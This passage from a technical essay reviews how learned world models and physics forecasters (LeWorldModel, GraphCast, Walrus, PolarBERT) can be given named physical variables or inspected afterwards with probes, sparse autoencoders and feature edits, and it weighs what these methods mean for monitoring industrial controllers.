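If the rod is at 0.10 radians and moving at 1 radian per second, the first pair of equations gives 0.12 and 0.98 for the next step. The latent numbers start at 1.10 and −0.90, and the second pair takes them to 1.10 and −0.86, which are the sum and difference of 0.12 and 0.98. Both models forecast equally well, but in the second, neither number is an angle or a velocity, or even has a sensible unit.

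*Social-JEPA* (2026) gives the general form of this substitution. If an encoder f and a predictor p have zero prediction error, then so do the encoder A f(x) and the predictor A p(A⁻¹z), for every invertible matrix A. The term that pushes LeWorldModel's latent states towards a Gaussian distribution narrows the choice of A by penalising stretching in one direction, but it does not penalise rotation, because rotating a round cloud of points does not change its shape.

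Separate pictures with no record of their order leave even more freedom. Researchers long hoped for disentanglement, in which a network finds the independent causes behind its data unaided. Suppose two independent causes have the same Gaussian distribution. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables that are also independent and have that distribution, so no statistic of the pictures can distinguish them from the original pair. The same problem arises with other distributions if the network can transform its variables nonlinearly, because it can stretch each cause until its distribution is Gaussian, rotate the pair, and undo the stretching. In 2019 Locatello and colleagues proved that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible in general without assumptions about the model and the data. The older field of nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent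 sources from nonlinear mixtures, had faced the same problem. Researchers in that field showed that the sources can be recovered with extra information about each sample, such as its recording time or group, provided that the sources vary with that information in enough different ways.

For a controlled system, the actions can be that extra information. Suppose an engineer requires the pendulum's first latent number to change only through the second, z₁′ = z₁ + 0.02z₂, and lets the torque enter only the rule for z₂. If z₁ were a mixture aθ + bv, a torque would change it within one step through the term bv. The rule forbids this, so b must be zero. What remains is a multiple of the angle and the same multiple of the velocity, and one labelled picture of the rod away from the vertical settles the multiple. (The argument assumes that the encoder mixes the two linearly.)

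A weaker result covers JEPAs trained with the Gaussian term. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) reports that, under Gaussian assumptions about the world, the learned state matches the true one up to a linear map. If the map is a rotation, distances to a goal are unchanged, so a planner that minimises distance works without named variables. Naming the variables also takes few labels, because two well-chosen labelled states are enough to undo a linear mixing of two variables. But the assumptions are demanding. In an experiment with a simulated robot arm, the result held when the data covered the arm's positions evenly and failed when the data came from a goal-seeking policy that kept returning to a small part of the space. Recordings from a working plant probably resemble the second case, since its operators hold it near a few chosen conditions.

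*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) adds that such results concern passive observation and do not establish that a model has identified the effect of each action. *DSReg* (2026) attempts to recover the individual variables instead of a mixture of them. Even if that succeeds, someone still has to work out which physical quantity each variable represents, such as temperature, and convert its values to physical units, such as degrees.

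### Named variables with known equations

Mao and colleagues attach the names during training. The version of their model that they recommend has three parts, which they train one after another, freezing each before they start the next:

1. An image autoencoder compresses each picture into 64 numbers and learns to reconstruct the picture from them. It then replaces the result with the nearest match from a codebook of 512 learned entries, which discards small visual variations.
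2. A physical encoder turns this visual code into named quantities, such as a position and an angle.
3. A dynamics model takes two consecutive physical states and an action and computes the next state. Engineers supply the form of its equations, and training finds between four and ten unknown parameters, such as a mass or a length.

The dynamics model needs two states because it computes the velocity from the difference between them. It can then take its own forecasts as input and predict as many steps ahead as a planner requires. The equation that produces each forecast treats the angle as an angle, so the model uses the named quantity by construction.

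The second part has to learn from labels, and exact labels are rare outside simulators. Mao and colleagues assume instead that a sensor can give a range that contains the true value. Suppose the pendulum's angle can vary between −0.5 and 0.5 radians, and the supervision has a width of 10 percent of that range, or 0.1 radians. The true angle is 0.20. To imitate an imperfect sensor, the researchers first shift the centre of the range by a random amount of up to 0.05 either way. If the shift is 0.03, the range runs from 0.18 to 0.28. They draw 50 values from it, which average about 0.23, and train the encoder to minimise

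(predicted angle − 0.23)².

This loss depends only on the average of the samples, not on the ends of the range. An encoder that outputs the true angle has a loss of 0.0009, while one that outputs 0.23 has a loss of zero. Each range therefore acts in practice much like one noisy label, although Mao and colleagues describe their supervision as strictly weaker than learning from noisy labels. The method works because the errors are random. Across a hundred pictures taken near 0.20 radians, the errors nearly cancel, and the encoder learns an angle close to the truth. A camera mounted with a tilt of 0.03 radians would shift every label the same way, and the encoder would learn the tilt along with the angle.

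The researchers tested the design on Cart Pole (a simulated pole balanced on a moving cart), Lunar Lander (a simulated spacecraft landing) and Donkey Car (a small racing car that steers by camera). For each, they collected 60,000 trajectories and compared forecasts up to 30 steps ahead, with ranges 0, 5 and 10 percent wide. On Donkey Car, the recommended version had lower and steadier errors than the other two-stage models, while the errors of two ordinary sequence networks grew rapidly. On Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the learned parameters came close to the simulators' true values. The Donkey Car's true parameters are unknown, so that test can show only that the forecasts stay stable.

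Evidence about control is more limited. Mao and colleagues gave reconstructed pictures to an existing controller and counted how often it still chose the right action. With exact labels, it did so 97.2 percent of the time on Cart Pole and 91.5 percent on Lunar Lander. With ranges 10 percent wide, the figures fell to 92.5 and 84.5 percent. The researchers call the actions largely unperturbed, which seems too favorable given that about one in six was wrong on Lunar Lander. A simpler version, which uses a single continuous encoder for both the visual and the physical variables, scored higher in all three environments at every width. The controller always acted on pictures, so the experiment does not test how well a controller would perform using the named variables directly.

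### Four principles

A related group, including Mao and Ruchkin, has tried to generalise from designs like this one. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as physically interpretable if some map v converts its latent state into the physical variables, and if its forecasts, once converted by v, follow the true physics. Like faithfulness, this definition allows mixing. The pendulum state above satisfies it, with v computing the angle as half the sum of z₁ and z₂. The principles require more structure than the definition does.

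The latent state can be organised by function. In a driving model, one group of variables could describe the car's own motion, another its motion relative to other road users, and a third everything else in the picture. Each group has its own encoder and its own term in the training loss.

*Each variable should respond only to changes in the quantity it represents.* If the scene gets darker, the variables that describe appearance should change and those that describe motion should stay the same. For the pendulum, rotating the picture by 0.1 radians should add 0.1 to the angle. An engineer can train for this by altering a picture in a known way and penalising the squared difference between the encoder's latent state and the one the alteration should produce.

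*Use every kind of supervision available.* Where exact labels exist, the model should learn from them directly. Where there are only ranges, it can learn from those, and where there is nothing it can at least favour smooth motion by penalising

(p₁ − 2p₂ + p₃)²

for three successive positions. Positions of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres cost nothing, while 1.0, 1.5 and 1.4 cost 0.36. That is a reasonable assumption for a car on an open road, but it would also penalise the correct positions of a ball bouncing off a wall.

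Dividing the model's output into parts is meant to make large models manageable and let verification tools deal with one part at a time. For example, a model could draw the pendulum's rod and the background separately, so that an engineer who wants to prove something about the rod could leave out the background.

### What the list of names leaves out

A list of physical quantities may be incomplete. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their equations may omit tyre slip, air resistance or actuator delays. They say the learned parameters can then partly compensate, though accuracy will suffer. This compensation can also make the parameters misleading. Suppose a 2-kilogram cart is subject to 2 newtons of friction that the equations omit. A push of 10 newtons accelerates it at 4 metres per second squared, so fitting a frictionless equation to that push gives a mass of 2.5 kilograms. For a push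 of 5 newtons, the model then predicts an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, when the true value is 1.5. The mass estimate is plausible but wrong, and an engineer may trust it more than an unlabelled number because it is labelled as a mass.

Models usually account for whatever the list omits by adding unnamed variables. *Phys-JEPA* (2026) divides the latent state of a time-series forecaster into a physical part, trained to match measured variables, and a residual part. The single-encoder version of Mao and colleagues' model is divided similarly, and its visual component is left to capture background movement and unmodelled friction. The unnamed variables make the forecasts more flexible but the names less reliable. If a learned predictor receives both parts, the residual can contain a copy of the temperature, and the predictor can use that copy instead of the named variable. An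 operator would then be monitoring a number that doesn't affect the forecast. A test like Liao and Cao's, which overwrites a value and measures the effect on the prediction, could reveal this problem, but a high probe score could not.

Information can also leak into the named variables. A *concept bottleneck* is a design that passes everything through named variables, and the recommended version of Mao and colleagues' model puts one between its pictures and its equations. A second term in the physical encoder's loss rewards the encoder for producing numbers from which another network can rebuild the visual code. The encoder could earn some of that reward by outputting 0.203 for an angle in a bright room and 0.201 for the same angle in a dim one. The harm is limited here because the equations use the number only as an angle, so the extra information can only make the forecast slightly worse.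 A neural predictor in place of the equations could learn to exploit it.

### Labels that a robot already has

All these designs need labels. There may be no instrument to measure many important quantities, such as the temperature deep inside a component, and a range is then as hard to get as an exact value. The position of a robot's own body is easier to label because its joint sensors record it continuously.

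Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, used these recordings to train PSG-JEPA, a version of LeWorldModel with two additional tasks. A small network is trained to compute the robot's joint angles and the state, position and orientation of its gripper from a single latent state. A second network receives two latent states, up to three steps apart, and is trained to compute how far each joint turned between them. They chose the turn rather than the actions as the target because different actions can have the same result. For example, a joint can end up three degrees further on by turning there directly or by turning five degrees forward and two back. They discard both networks after training, so the finished model takes only images as input and needs no extra computation to run.

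They then froze the encoder and trained new probes on it, using a simulated arm that moves a cube. The clearest change was in the gripper's yaw, its rotation about the vertical axis. The correlation between the probe's output and the true yaw was at most 0.11 for LeWorldModel and for a variant that also learned to predict actions, and 0.98 for PSG-JEPA. For the joint angles, a linear probe's correlation rose from 0.71 to 0.83, which still leaves nearly a third of the variation unexplained. Both quantities were among the training targets, so some improvement is unsurprising. The gripper's velocity was not a target, but the linear probe's correlation for it still rose from 0.44 to 0.69.

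PSG-JEPA also improved control. Yan and colleagues trained a small planner on each frozen encoder and gave it 200 goals. After five passes through the training data, the planner reached 95.0 percent of the goals with PSG-JEPA and 80.7 percent with LeWorldModel. After a hundred passes, it reached only 89.7 percent with LeWorldModel. On a real two-armed robot, with 50 trials of each of three tasks, the average success rate was 79.3 percent with PSG-JEPA and 60.0 percent with LeWorldModel. For water pouring, the rates were 80 and 60 percent.

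It would be natural to conclude that the robot did better because its state had become readable. The researchers' own ablation points elsewhere. With only the task of computing the current state, the average correlation of the linear state probes rose from 0.68 to 0.93, but planning success hardly moved, from 80.7 to 81.3 percent. With only the task of computing the joints' movement, the probes stayed at 0.69 and planning success reached 93.3 percent. Nearly all of the planning gain therefore came from the task that did little for the readability of individual states. (Policy training on a separate set of simulated tasks did not separate the two so clearly: each alone gave about 80 percent, against 77.7 for neither and 85.3 for both.)

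### A readable state that is no easier to forecast

In *JEPA-x*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same separation in a different experiment. They trained models on 22 simulated tabletop tasks, such as stacking, pushing and inserting a plug. The baseline was again LeWorldModel, and they compared it with a version that also had to output the objects' positions and orientations.

To measure how easily a latent state can be forecast, they froze each encoder and replaced the predictor trained alongside it with a new one. This removes any advantage the encoder and its original predictor gained by adapting to each other. They report the new predictor's error relative to a forecast that nothing will change. Having the model output the physical state raised the R² for the position of the handled object from 0.978 to 0.991. The forecast error rose from 0.361 to 0.373, and control success went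 from 53.6 to 53.7 percent. Having the model predict the next physical state instead of the current one did not help either.

Their alternative, JEPA-x, treats the physical state as a second view of the scene. During training, one encoder processes the pictures and another processes the simulator's record of shapes, positions and orientations. A shared predictor advances both encoders' latent states, and each of its two predictions has to match the next latent states of both the picture and the physical record, giving four comparisons at every step. The researchers then remove the physical encoder, so the finished model again takes only pictures as input. The table shows the effects of changing parts of this scheme.

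| Training | Relative forecast error | Control success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 0.361 | 53.6 |
| Output the physical state | 0.373 | 53.7 |
| Copy the physical encoder's latent state | 0.516 | 57.7 |
| Shared predictor, no cross-prediction | 0.309 | 56.7 |
| Align the two latent states at each moment | 0.158 | 72.6 |
| Cross-prediction with separate predictors | 0.101 | 73.0 |
| JEPA-x | 0.104 | 78.2 |
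| JEPA-x with the wrong physical record for each film | 0.540 | 3.6 |

The physical information clearly matters, since attaching the wrong record to each film almost destroyed control. It helped by shaping how the latent state changes under an action. The object's position was no easier to decode from the JEPA-x model itself than from the baseline, with an R² of 0.978 for both.

This weakens the case for naming, though less than the table suggests. On the tabletop tasks, the baseline's position score was already close to its ceiling, so a state target could improve it little. On a separate block-moving task, where the baseline's R² was only 0.879, the same kind of target raised it to 0.983, cut the forecast error from 0.507 to 0.393 and improved control from 64.9 to 70.2 percent. JEPA-x reached 78.7 percent. On two of the four single tasks, however, JEPA-x forecast more accurately than the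 baseline but controlled no better. Wen and colleagues also list as limits that all their tests used simulation, rigid objects and a complete physical record for every film.

JEPA-x improved control, but it did not tie its internal variables to named physical quantities. Its two encoders are trained together and may settle on any shared set of coordinates, and Wen and colleagues say that the method does not impose a canonical physical representation. To get a variable called "angle" from the trained model, an engineer has to fit a readout to it, as with the baseline.

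## Inspecting a model after it has been trained

Some researchers would leave training alone and interpret the model only afterwards. Their main argument is that the most accurate forecasting models are often large networks trained on broad data without physical labels. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, learned from about forty years of atmospheric records. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) counts it among the models whose accuracy reaches and sometimes exceeds that of traditional physics-based solvers. Walrus, a model of fluids and fluid-like materials from Polymathic AI, has 1.3 billion weights and learned from nineteen kinds of simulation, from acoustics to plasmas, and no short list of named variables would suit them all.

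Inspection may also reveal quantities that nobody thought to look for. MacMillan and Ouellette found one signal inside GraphCast that tracks the extent of Arctic sea ice through the year and another that tracks Antarctic sea ice, although sea ice is neither an input nor an output of the model. They suggest that GraphCast infers the ice from the weather, but note that they have shown only a correlation. Inspection does not reduce accuracy, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. However, it is hard to establish that a signal represents what it appears to represent and that the model relies on it.

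### What a probe can learn by itself

Since a probe learns from labelled examples, the main risk is that it computes the quantity itself instead of reading it from the encoder's output. If an encoder passed on two consecutive pictures unchanged, a large network used as the probe could compute the angular velocity from the pixels and would score close to 1, although the encoder had extracted nothing. The score would show only that the velocity is observable from the pictures. Researchers therefore often prefer linear probes, which can only compute a weighted sum of the latent numbers.

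Even a linear probe can accurately predict a physical quantity, such as an angle, from the outputs of an untrained encoder. An encoder with random weights and hundreds of outputs computes hundreds of arbitrary functions of the image, and some weighted sum of them may follow the angle closely. An engineer can see how much training contributed by fitting the same probe to an untrained copy of the model and comparing the scores.

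A probe may also pick up something that is only correlated with the quantity it is meant to measure. If someone filmed all the wide swings in the afternoon, when the room was brighter, a probe for the pendulum's energy could score well by reading the brightness. Testing it on new films from the same sessions would not reveal the mistake, because the wide swings in those films are bright too. Comparing wide and narrow swings filmed in the same light would reveal it.

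Large models have many layers, so researchers also have to decide which ones to probe. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) probes every layer of two video encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2. V-JEPA 2 was trained to predict the latent representations of hidden parts of a video, while VideoMAE V2 was trained to reconstruct the missing pixels. Averaging a layer's activity across all patches of the video can hide where and when something happens, so the study adds probes that keep the patches separate.

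In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), a linear classifier at each layer of a twelve-layer VideoMAE model learned to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones. Accuracy was highest at layer 5, within a plateau that covered the early and middle layers. This shows which layers make the distinction easiest to detect, but not which features the classifier uses. An object that vanishes behind a screen breaks a law of physics, but it may also produce an unusual sequence of images that a classifier could detect without any representation of mass or motion.

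### Finding features without labels

Probes can test only for quantities that someone has already named and measured. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a second network that researchers train on the finished model's internal activity to undo a kind of mixing that makes single neurons hard to interpret.

Suppose that a layer of only two neurons has to represent three things that rarely occur in the same place: a storm, sea ice and heavy rain. The network can assign each of them a direction in the plane of the two neurons' values, 120 degrees apart:

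storm = (1, 0), ice = (−0.5, 0.87), rain = (−0.5, −0.87).

Ice of strength 2 then produces the activity (−1, 1.73). The first neuron responds to all three things, so its value alone is little evidence of any of them. The three directions also add up to zero, so storm, ice and rain at strengths 1, 3 and 1 would produce the same activity as ice alone at strength 2. A sparse autoencoder selects the explanation with the smallest total strength.

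Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, use a standard version. Let h be the list of numbers that the model computes at some layer. The autoencoder turns it into a longer list z of feature strengths and then tries to rebuild h from them:

z = ReLU(W h + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D + c

loss = average of [ ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_D) ].

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector d_k is the direction of feature k, and training finds it along with W, b and c. The squared term penalizes reconstruction error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on activity. In the example, the activity penalty is 2λ for the explanation with ice alone and 5λ for the one with all three. Training keeps every d_k at length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce this penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

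MacMillan and Ouellette replaced the penalty on active features with a fixed limit on their number. GraphCast describes the atmosphere with 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points around the globe. Their autoencoder has 4,096 features and keeps only the 32 strongest at each point. To find a feature for tropical cyclones, they compared every feature with maps on which people had marked the storms. They scored the match with F1, which is 1 if the feature picks out exactly the marked points and 0 if it misses them all. The best feature scored 0.48, while the best single neuron scored 0.01. A feature would score 0.48 if, for example, about half of the points it picked out lay in cyclones and it picked out about half of all cyclone points. The best feature is far from a perfect detector, but it follows individual storms in every major ocean basin.

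The loss has no term for physics, so a feature may have no physical meaning. Some of GraphCast's features follow the mesh of points on which the model computes, regardless of the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its features also varied with the time of day and the season, because the weather data do. Such a rhythm is therefore not evidence that the model has learned anything. But the features from the random copy mostly marked out fixed regions of the globe, and seemed much less related to weather patterns than those from the trained model.

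### Changing a feature and watching the output

An intervention changes a feature inside the model and lets the model finish its computation. Patil and colleagues write the change as

h′ = h − α z_k d_k.

Setting α to 1 removes feature k, 0.5 halves it, and a negative value strengthens it. The formula changes the model's own activity h rather than the reconstruction ĥ, so it does not add the autoencoder's errors to the result.

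Patil and colleagues also distinguish three claims that people often confuse. *Alignment* means that a feature correlates with a physical quantity. *Functional relevance* means that changing the feature changes the output. *Causal evidence* means that directly changing the model's hidden state alters the output in a structured way, for instance only in the region where the feature is active. Functional relevance is easy to show, since a large enough change in almost any direction alters a network's output. Showing that the model uses the feature also requires the output to change as physics predicts.

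The structure also has to be something that the edit could have failed to produce. Patil and colleagues studied networks trained with a physics-informed loss, and they edited the last hidden layer, which the network combines linearly into its output u. Removing a feature there changes the output by

Δu = α z_k (w · d_k),

where w holds the output weights. The bracket has the same value at every place and time, so a map of the change has exactly the same shape as a map of the feature's activity. Patil and colleagues treat the match between the two maps as mechanistic evidence, but the algebra guarantees it for any feature that affects the output at all. An edit in the middle of a network is a better test, because later layers still have to turn it into a forecast and could ignore it or produce nonsense.

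### A stronger hurricane and a late vortex

MacMillan and Ouellette edited the cyclone feature at the eighth of GraphCast's sixteen layers. They started a forecast of Hurricane Ida on 28 August 2021, as the storm began to intensify rapidly, and ran it for ten days in six-hour steps. At every step they multiplied the feature by a fixed factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Higher factors lowered the central pressure and strengthened the wind, while lower factors weakened the storm. The storm kept roughly to its path and died away over land in every forecast except the one with a factor of 1.5, in which it grew unphysically and without limit. Other cyclones responded similarly.

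The more interesting test is whether wind and pressure changed together. Around the eye of a hurricane, the inward push of the pressure roughly balances the effects of the circular motion and the Earth's rotation:

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + f v.

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the eye, v the wind speed around it, and f a number that depends on latitude. At 50 kilometres from the eye and 28 degrees north, a wind of 50 metres per second requires the surface to rise by 5.4 metres per kilometre. A 20 percent increase in wind, to 60 metres per second, requires a slope over 40 percent steeper, at 7.8 metres per kilometre. An edit that increased the wind without changing the slope would break this balance. For moderate changes to the feature, the winds in the edited forecasts stayed close to those implied by the pressure field. The forecasts also largely satisfied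 the conservation of mass and the vertical balance between pressure and gravity.

This is the best evidence so far that a large, freely trained model can contain and use a physical feature. In Liao and Cao's pendulum network, energy was perfectly readable, but the forecast did not use it. The remaining doubt, raised by MacMillan and Ouellette themselves, is that the later layers may repair damaged activity and pull it back towards familiar weather. The balance between wind and pressure would then reflect the repair and be weaker evidence of what the cyclone feature represents.

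In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) used features to correct a model. When a fluid flows past a cylinder, vortices peel off each side in turn and drift downstream. Fast learned models of this flow often reproduce the pattern, but their vortices arrive steadily later or earlier than the real ones. Retraining the model each time would be slow, so Hu and colleagues looked for an edit that would shift the timing.

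They searched for pairs of features that oscillate at the same frequency a quarter of a cycle apart, like cos ωt and sin ωt. Rotating such a pair through an angle φ gives

cos ωt cos φ − sin ωt sin φ = cos(ωt + φ)

cos ωt sin φ + sin ωt cos φ = sin(ωt + φ),

which is the same oscillation at a later point in its cycle. Multiplying the features by 1.2 would make the oscillation larger and leave its timing unchanged, and holding them at a constant value would stop it altogether.

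Hu and colleagues tested the edits on a shift of eight frames, about a third of a cycle, and measured the fraction of the squared error in the velocity along the channel that each edit removed. The table compares three simpler edits with rotations of the sparse features, the model's principal components (the directions in which its activity varies most) and its raw activity.

| Edit | Share of the error removed (%) |
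|---|---|
| Rotate pairs of sparse features | 26.1 |
| Rotate pairs of principal components | 16.0 |
| Rotate pairs of raw activity values | 4.1 |
| Add a constant to sparse features | 0.0 |
| Multiply sparse features by a factor | −118.6 |
| Hold sparse features constant | −494.1 |

The sparse features were clearly the best place to make the change, but the correction was small. The typical error fell from about 1.15 to 0.99 times the typical size of the target velocity, so most of it remained. Hu and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. They chose the settings and measured the result on the same simulation, and the target was the model's own forecast shifted by eight frames, not a measurement from a real flow.

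### Different runs, different features

For plant engineers who want to monitor a feature for years, it matters whether that feature is a property of the model or of one particular autoencoder. Patil and colleagues trained three autoencoders with different random starting points on each of their networks and matched the features as closely as they could. The average cosine between paired directions was 0.35, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, and only 1.5 percent of the pairs exceeded 0.7. Chance alone would produce a substantial part of that average, because in 128 dimensions a random direction has a cosine of about 0.26 with the nearest of 512 other random directions.

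For each of the six equations the networks had learned to solve, some feature still correlated strongly with a physical quantity, such as the slope or amplitude of the solution. Average correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.94. Two further results in the study are evidence against concluding from this that the physics is robust even if the individual features are not.

The highest correlation came from a network that had failed. Its task was to describe a wave moving at speed 30, whose height depends only on x − 30t, where x is position and t is time. The network's solution had an error of 95 percent, yet one of its features had a correlation of 0.95 with x − 30t. Patil and colleagues see this as useful for diagnosis because it shows which part of the physics a failing network has learned. But it could mislead someone monitoring the network in service, because the feature would have looked normal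 while the output was almost entirely wrong.

Patil and colleagues also compared each aligned feature with ten others with similar average activity but no special alignment. If aligned features have a distinct role, removing one should have a more concentrated effect than removing one of the others, which by their definition gives a negative score. The score was negative for two of the six equations, at −0.025 and −0.013, and averaged +0.032 over all six. They count the positive scores as successes, which contradicts their definition, so the comparison does not support a special role for aligned features.

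GraphCast's cyclone feature does somewhat better on this kind of test. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders at each of the model's sixteen layers and compared them on 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. At the eighth layer, every autoencoder had a feature that marked the position of cyclones, with a typical F1 between 0.35 and 0.51. In some autoencoders this feature scored far higher than any other, but in one the second-best feature was only 0.03 behind. Feature numbers are not comparable between autoencoders. For example, feature 1710 follows Arctic sea ice in MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoder but responds to cyclones in one of Liu and colleagues'.

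No single feature represented a cyclone on its own. Liu and colleagues measured how many features each property of a storm was spread across, using a count that equals n when n features share the property equally. The count was about 19 for position, 60 for the pressure pattern and 703 for intensity. An engineer who monitored a single feature would therefore see only part of what the model represents about the storm, particularly about its intensity.

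What a feature tracks can also depend on its layer. From the eighth layer on, the feature that best matched a storm's present position matched its position six hours later even better. This makes sense for a model that forecasts six hours ahead, but it could mislead an operator who compared the feature with a current satellite image. Liu and colleagues stress that their results show what the features correspond to, not whether the model uses them.

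Walrus has proved harder to interpret. In *Physics Steering* (2025), Fear and colleagues applied steering vectors to it, which are directions that researchers add to a model's internal activity. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics* (2026), Rosenfeld and Sonnewald instead trained an autoencoder with 22,528 features on the middle block of Walrus's 40. They chose a simple flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and roll up into vortices. To find features worth examining, they ranked them by how closely their activity over time followed enstrophy, the total squared rate of rotation in the fluid.

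The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy, far above the 0.30 that Rosenfeld and Sonnewald took as the limit of chance. But roughly a tenth of all features, which would be more than two thousand, also exceeded that limit. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald conclude that enstrophy does not single out the features that matter. So many features may have exceeded the limit partly because they set it by shuffling the enstrophy values in time, which destroys any trend. Enstrophy tends to fall as this flow runs down, so any feature that fades during the simulation would correlate strongly with it.

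Early in two simulations with different viscosities, maps of the top features looked promising because the same features were active in the same bands of fluid. Later the patterns shifted or dissolved, even around vortices of similar shape. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald cannot tell whether Walrus represents the later flow in a way that people do not recognise or whether their method, which uses one layer and one autoencoder, misses a structure that is there. The forecasts also had too much motion at the smallest scales and too little at intermediate ones. This error was not visible to the eye, but a standard energy spectrum revealed it, and computing it did not require looking inside the model.

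### Physical features that the output ignores

The most careful study of how a trained model uses its internal representation comes from neutrino physics. IceCube is a telescope made of light sensors frozen into the Antarctic ice, which record faint flashes when neutrinos interact there. PolarBERT, a network trained on simulated IceCube recordings, condenses each event into 256 numbers, from which an output network computes the neutrino's direction. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on these numbers and set strict conditions for naming a feature.

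Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues first required each candidate feature to pick out a class of events in data not used to find it. They then compared only events with similar brightness, pulse count and direction, to remove the influence of those quantities. The strongest feature responds to bright events with few noise-prone pulses. It scored 0.91 at telling these events from noisy, dim ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and at worst 0.79 after the matching. Most other candidates failed. The researchers repeated the search with new autoencoders, and three of four training runs produced a version of this feature that met all the conditions.

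They then removed the feature and recomputed the direction with the output network. The error changed by 0.03 degrees, about the same as after removing an unrelated feature. For comparison, replacing all 256 numbers with their averages moves the predicted direction by 56 degrees. Removing a whole family of 194 related features changed the error by 0.02 degrees. Copying the values typical of clean events into noisy ones had no effect either. The output network receives only these 256 numbers, so it could not have got the information from anywhere else.

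One feature did matter for the predicted direction. Setting it to zero raised the error by 15 degrees on bright, clean events, and raising or lowering it from its natural value made the predictions worse. Its average activity rises with brightness, but it did not meet the conditions for a name because it does not separate bright events from dim ones. Similarly, the combination of the 256 numbers to which the predicted direction is most sensitive was stable across data sets but matched no physical quantity that the researchers tested.

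Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues next trained a second output network on the same 256 numbers to predict the size of the error in the direction. This network did use the named features. Removing the bright-and-clean feature raised its predicted error by about a third, and removing the family of 194 roughly doubled it. A physicist would expect this, since a faint and noisy event gives less information about where the neutrino came from. Because a model can use a quantity for one output but not for another, an engineer has to check each output separately.

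The new output helped to identify the events with small errors. The median error was 51 degrees over all events, 20 degrees for the fifth with the most light, and 3.2 degrees for the fifth with the smallest predicted errors. The named features were not necessary for this result, because the second network reads all 256 numbers and might have done just as well if nobody had inspected the model. But finding those features led to the idea for the second network and helped to explain why it works.

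The study also shows that a sparse autoencoder can miss information the model represents. A linear probe distinguished events with large direction errors from those with small ones, with a score of 0.93, but no single autoencoder feature met the conditions for that task. Probes also recovered information about the shape of the light pattern, for which there was no validated feature. A feature for depth in the detector was very clear in an autoencoder on the second layer but absent from the one on the last layer. If a search through one autoencoder finds no feature for coolant pressure, the model may still represent it.

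### What an engineer could do with a feature

GraphCast forecasts the weather, Walrus and the cylinder model imitate simulations, and PolarBERT interprets recordings, but none of them controls anything. V-JEPA 2 comes closest, since robots can use it to plan how to handle objects without task-specific training, as *Probing the Latent World* (2026) notes. But *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* probes its frozen encoder, not the choices of a robot that relies on it. How a physical feature behaves inside a working control loop is still an open question.

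If engineers at a plant find a feature in their controller's model that follows the coolant temperature, they could display it beside the thermometer reading and raise an alarm when the two disagree, because the model may be about to act on a wrong estimate of the plant's state. This makes sense only if the controller uses the feature. PolarBERT's direction output, for example, did not use the feature found in that model. The engineers would therefore first have to raise the feature by the equivalent of five degrees at many operating points and check that the forecast temperature and the resulting valve command change by the right amounts. They would also need to know whether the feature represents the current temperature or the temperature at the next step.

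Anyone inspecting a trained model would have to repeat the work after every update. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues compared PolarBERT before and after training it to predict direction and found that a linear probe's R² for the total light had fallen from 0.997 to 0.960. The loss is small, but nothing in the training protected that information, and a longer or narrower round of training could remove more. A new autoencoder would also number and divide the features differently, so any alarm that refers to a feature by its number would have to be set up again.

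Edited features can also be used to create test cases. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest using them to generate unlikely storms without running large sets of forecasts. Engineers could generate rare plant transients in the same way to see how the controller responds. Each case would need to be checked against known physical balances before anyone drew conclusions from it, as the runaway hurricane shows. Passing that check would still not show that the real plant could behave that way.

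A second output that predicts the controller's own error may be the most practical of these uses, because people can use it without agreeing on what any single feature means. Control could pass to an operator or a simpler controller whenever the predicted error exceeded a threshold, which would need to be calibrated on data from the plant. PolarBERT's error estimates were close to the truth for the events it rated most reliable, but at intermediate values the true errors tended to be larger than predicted. The threshold might well fall in that range.

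## Leaving the representation opaque and guarding the controller's actions

Whether a robot meets a safety requirement such as never spilling hot oil depends on what it does, not on whether people can interpret its latent state. Some engineers conclude that they should limit a controller's actions and stop trying to read its internal variables. A guard that checks actions can work with any controller, including a person at a joystick. It can also protect against failures that nobody knows how to describe with equations. For example, whether sweets fall out of a soft, open bag depends on the position of every sweet and every fold in the bag, but anyone can tell from a photograph that they have fallen out.

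### Judging a reactor controller by its results

Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) call for "outcome-space guarantees over executed actions" in their nuclear engineering paper, *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*. They trained a language model with 360 million weights to move the control rods of a simulated pressurised-water reactor. The model takes the present and target power and outputs a position, a time and a speed for each of two banks (groups) of rods.

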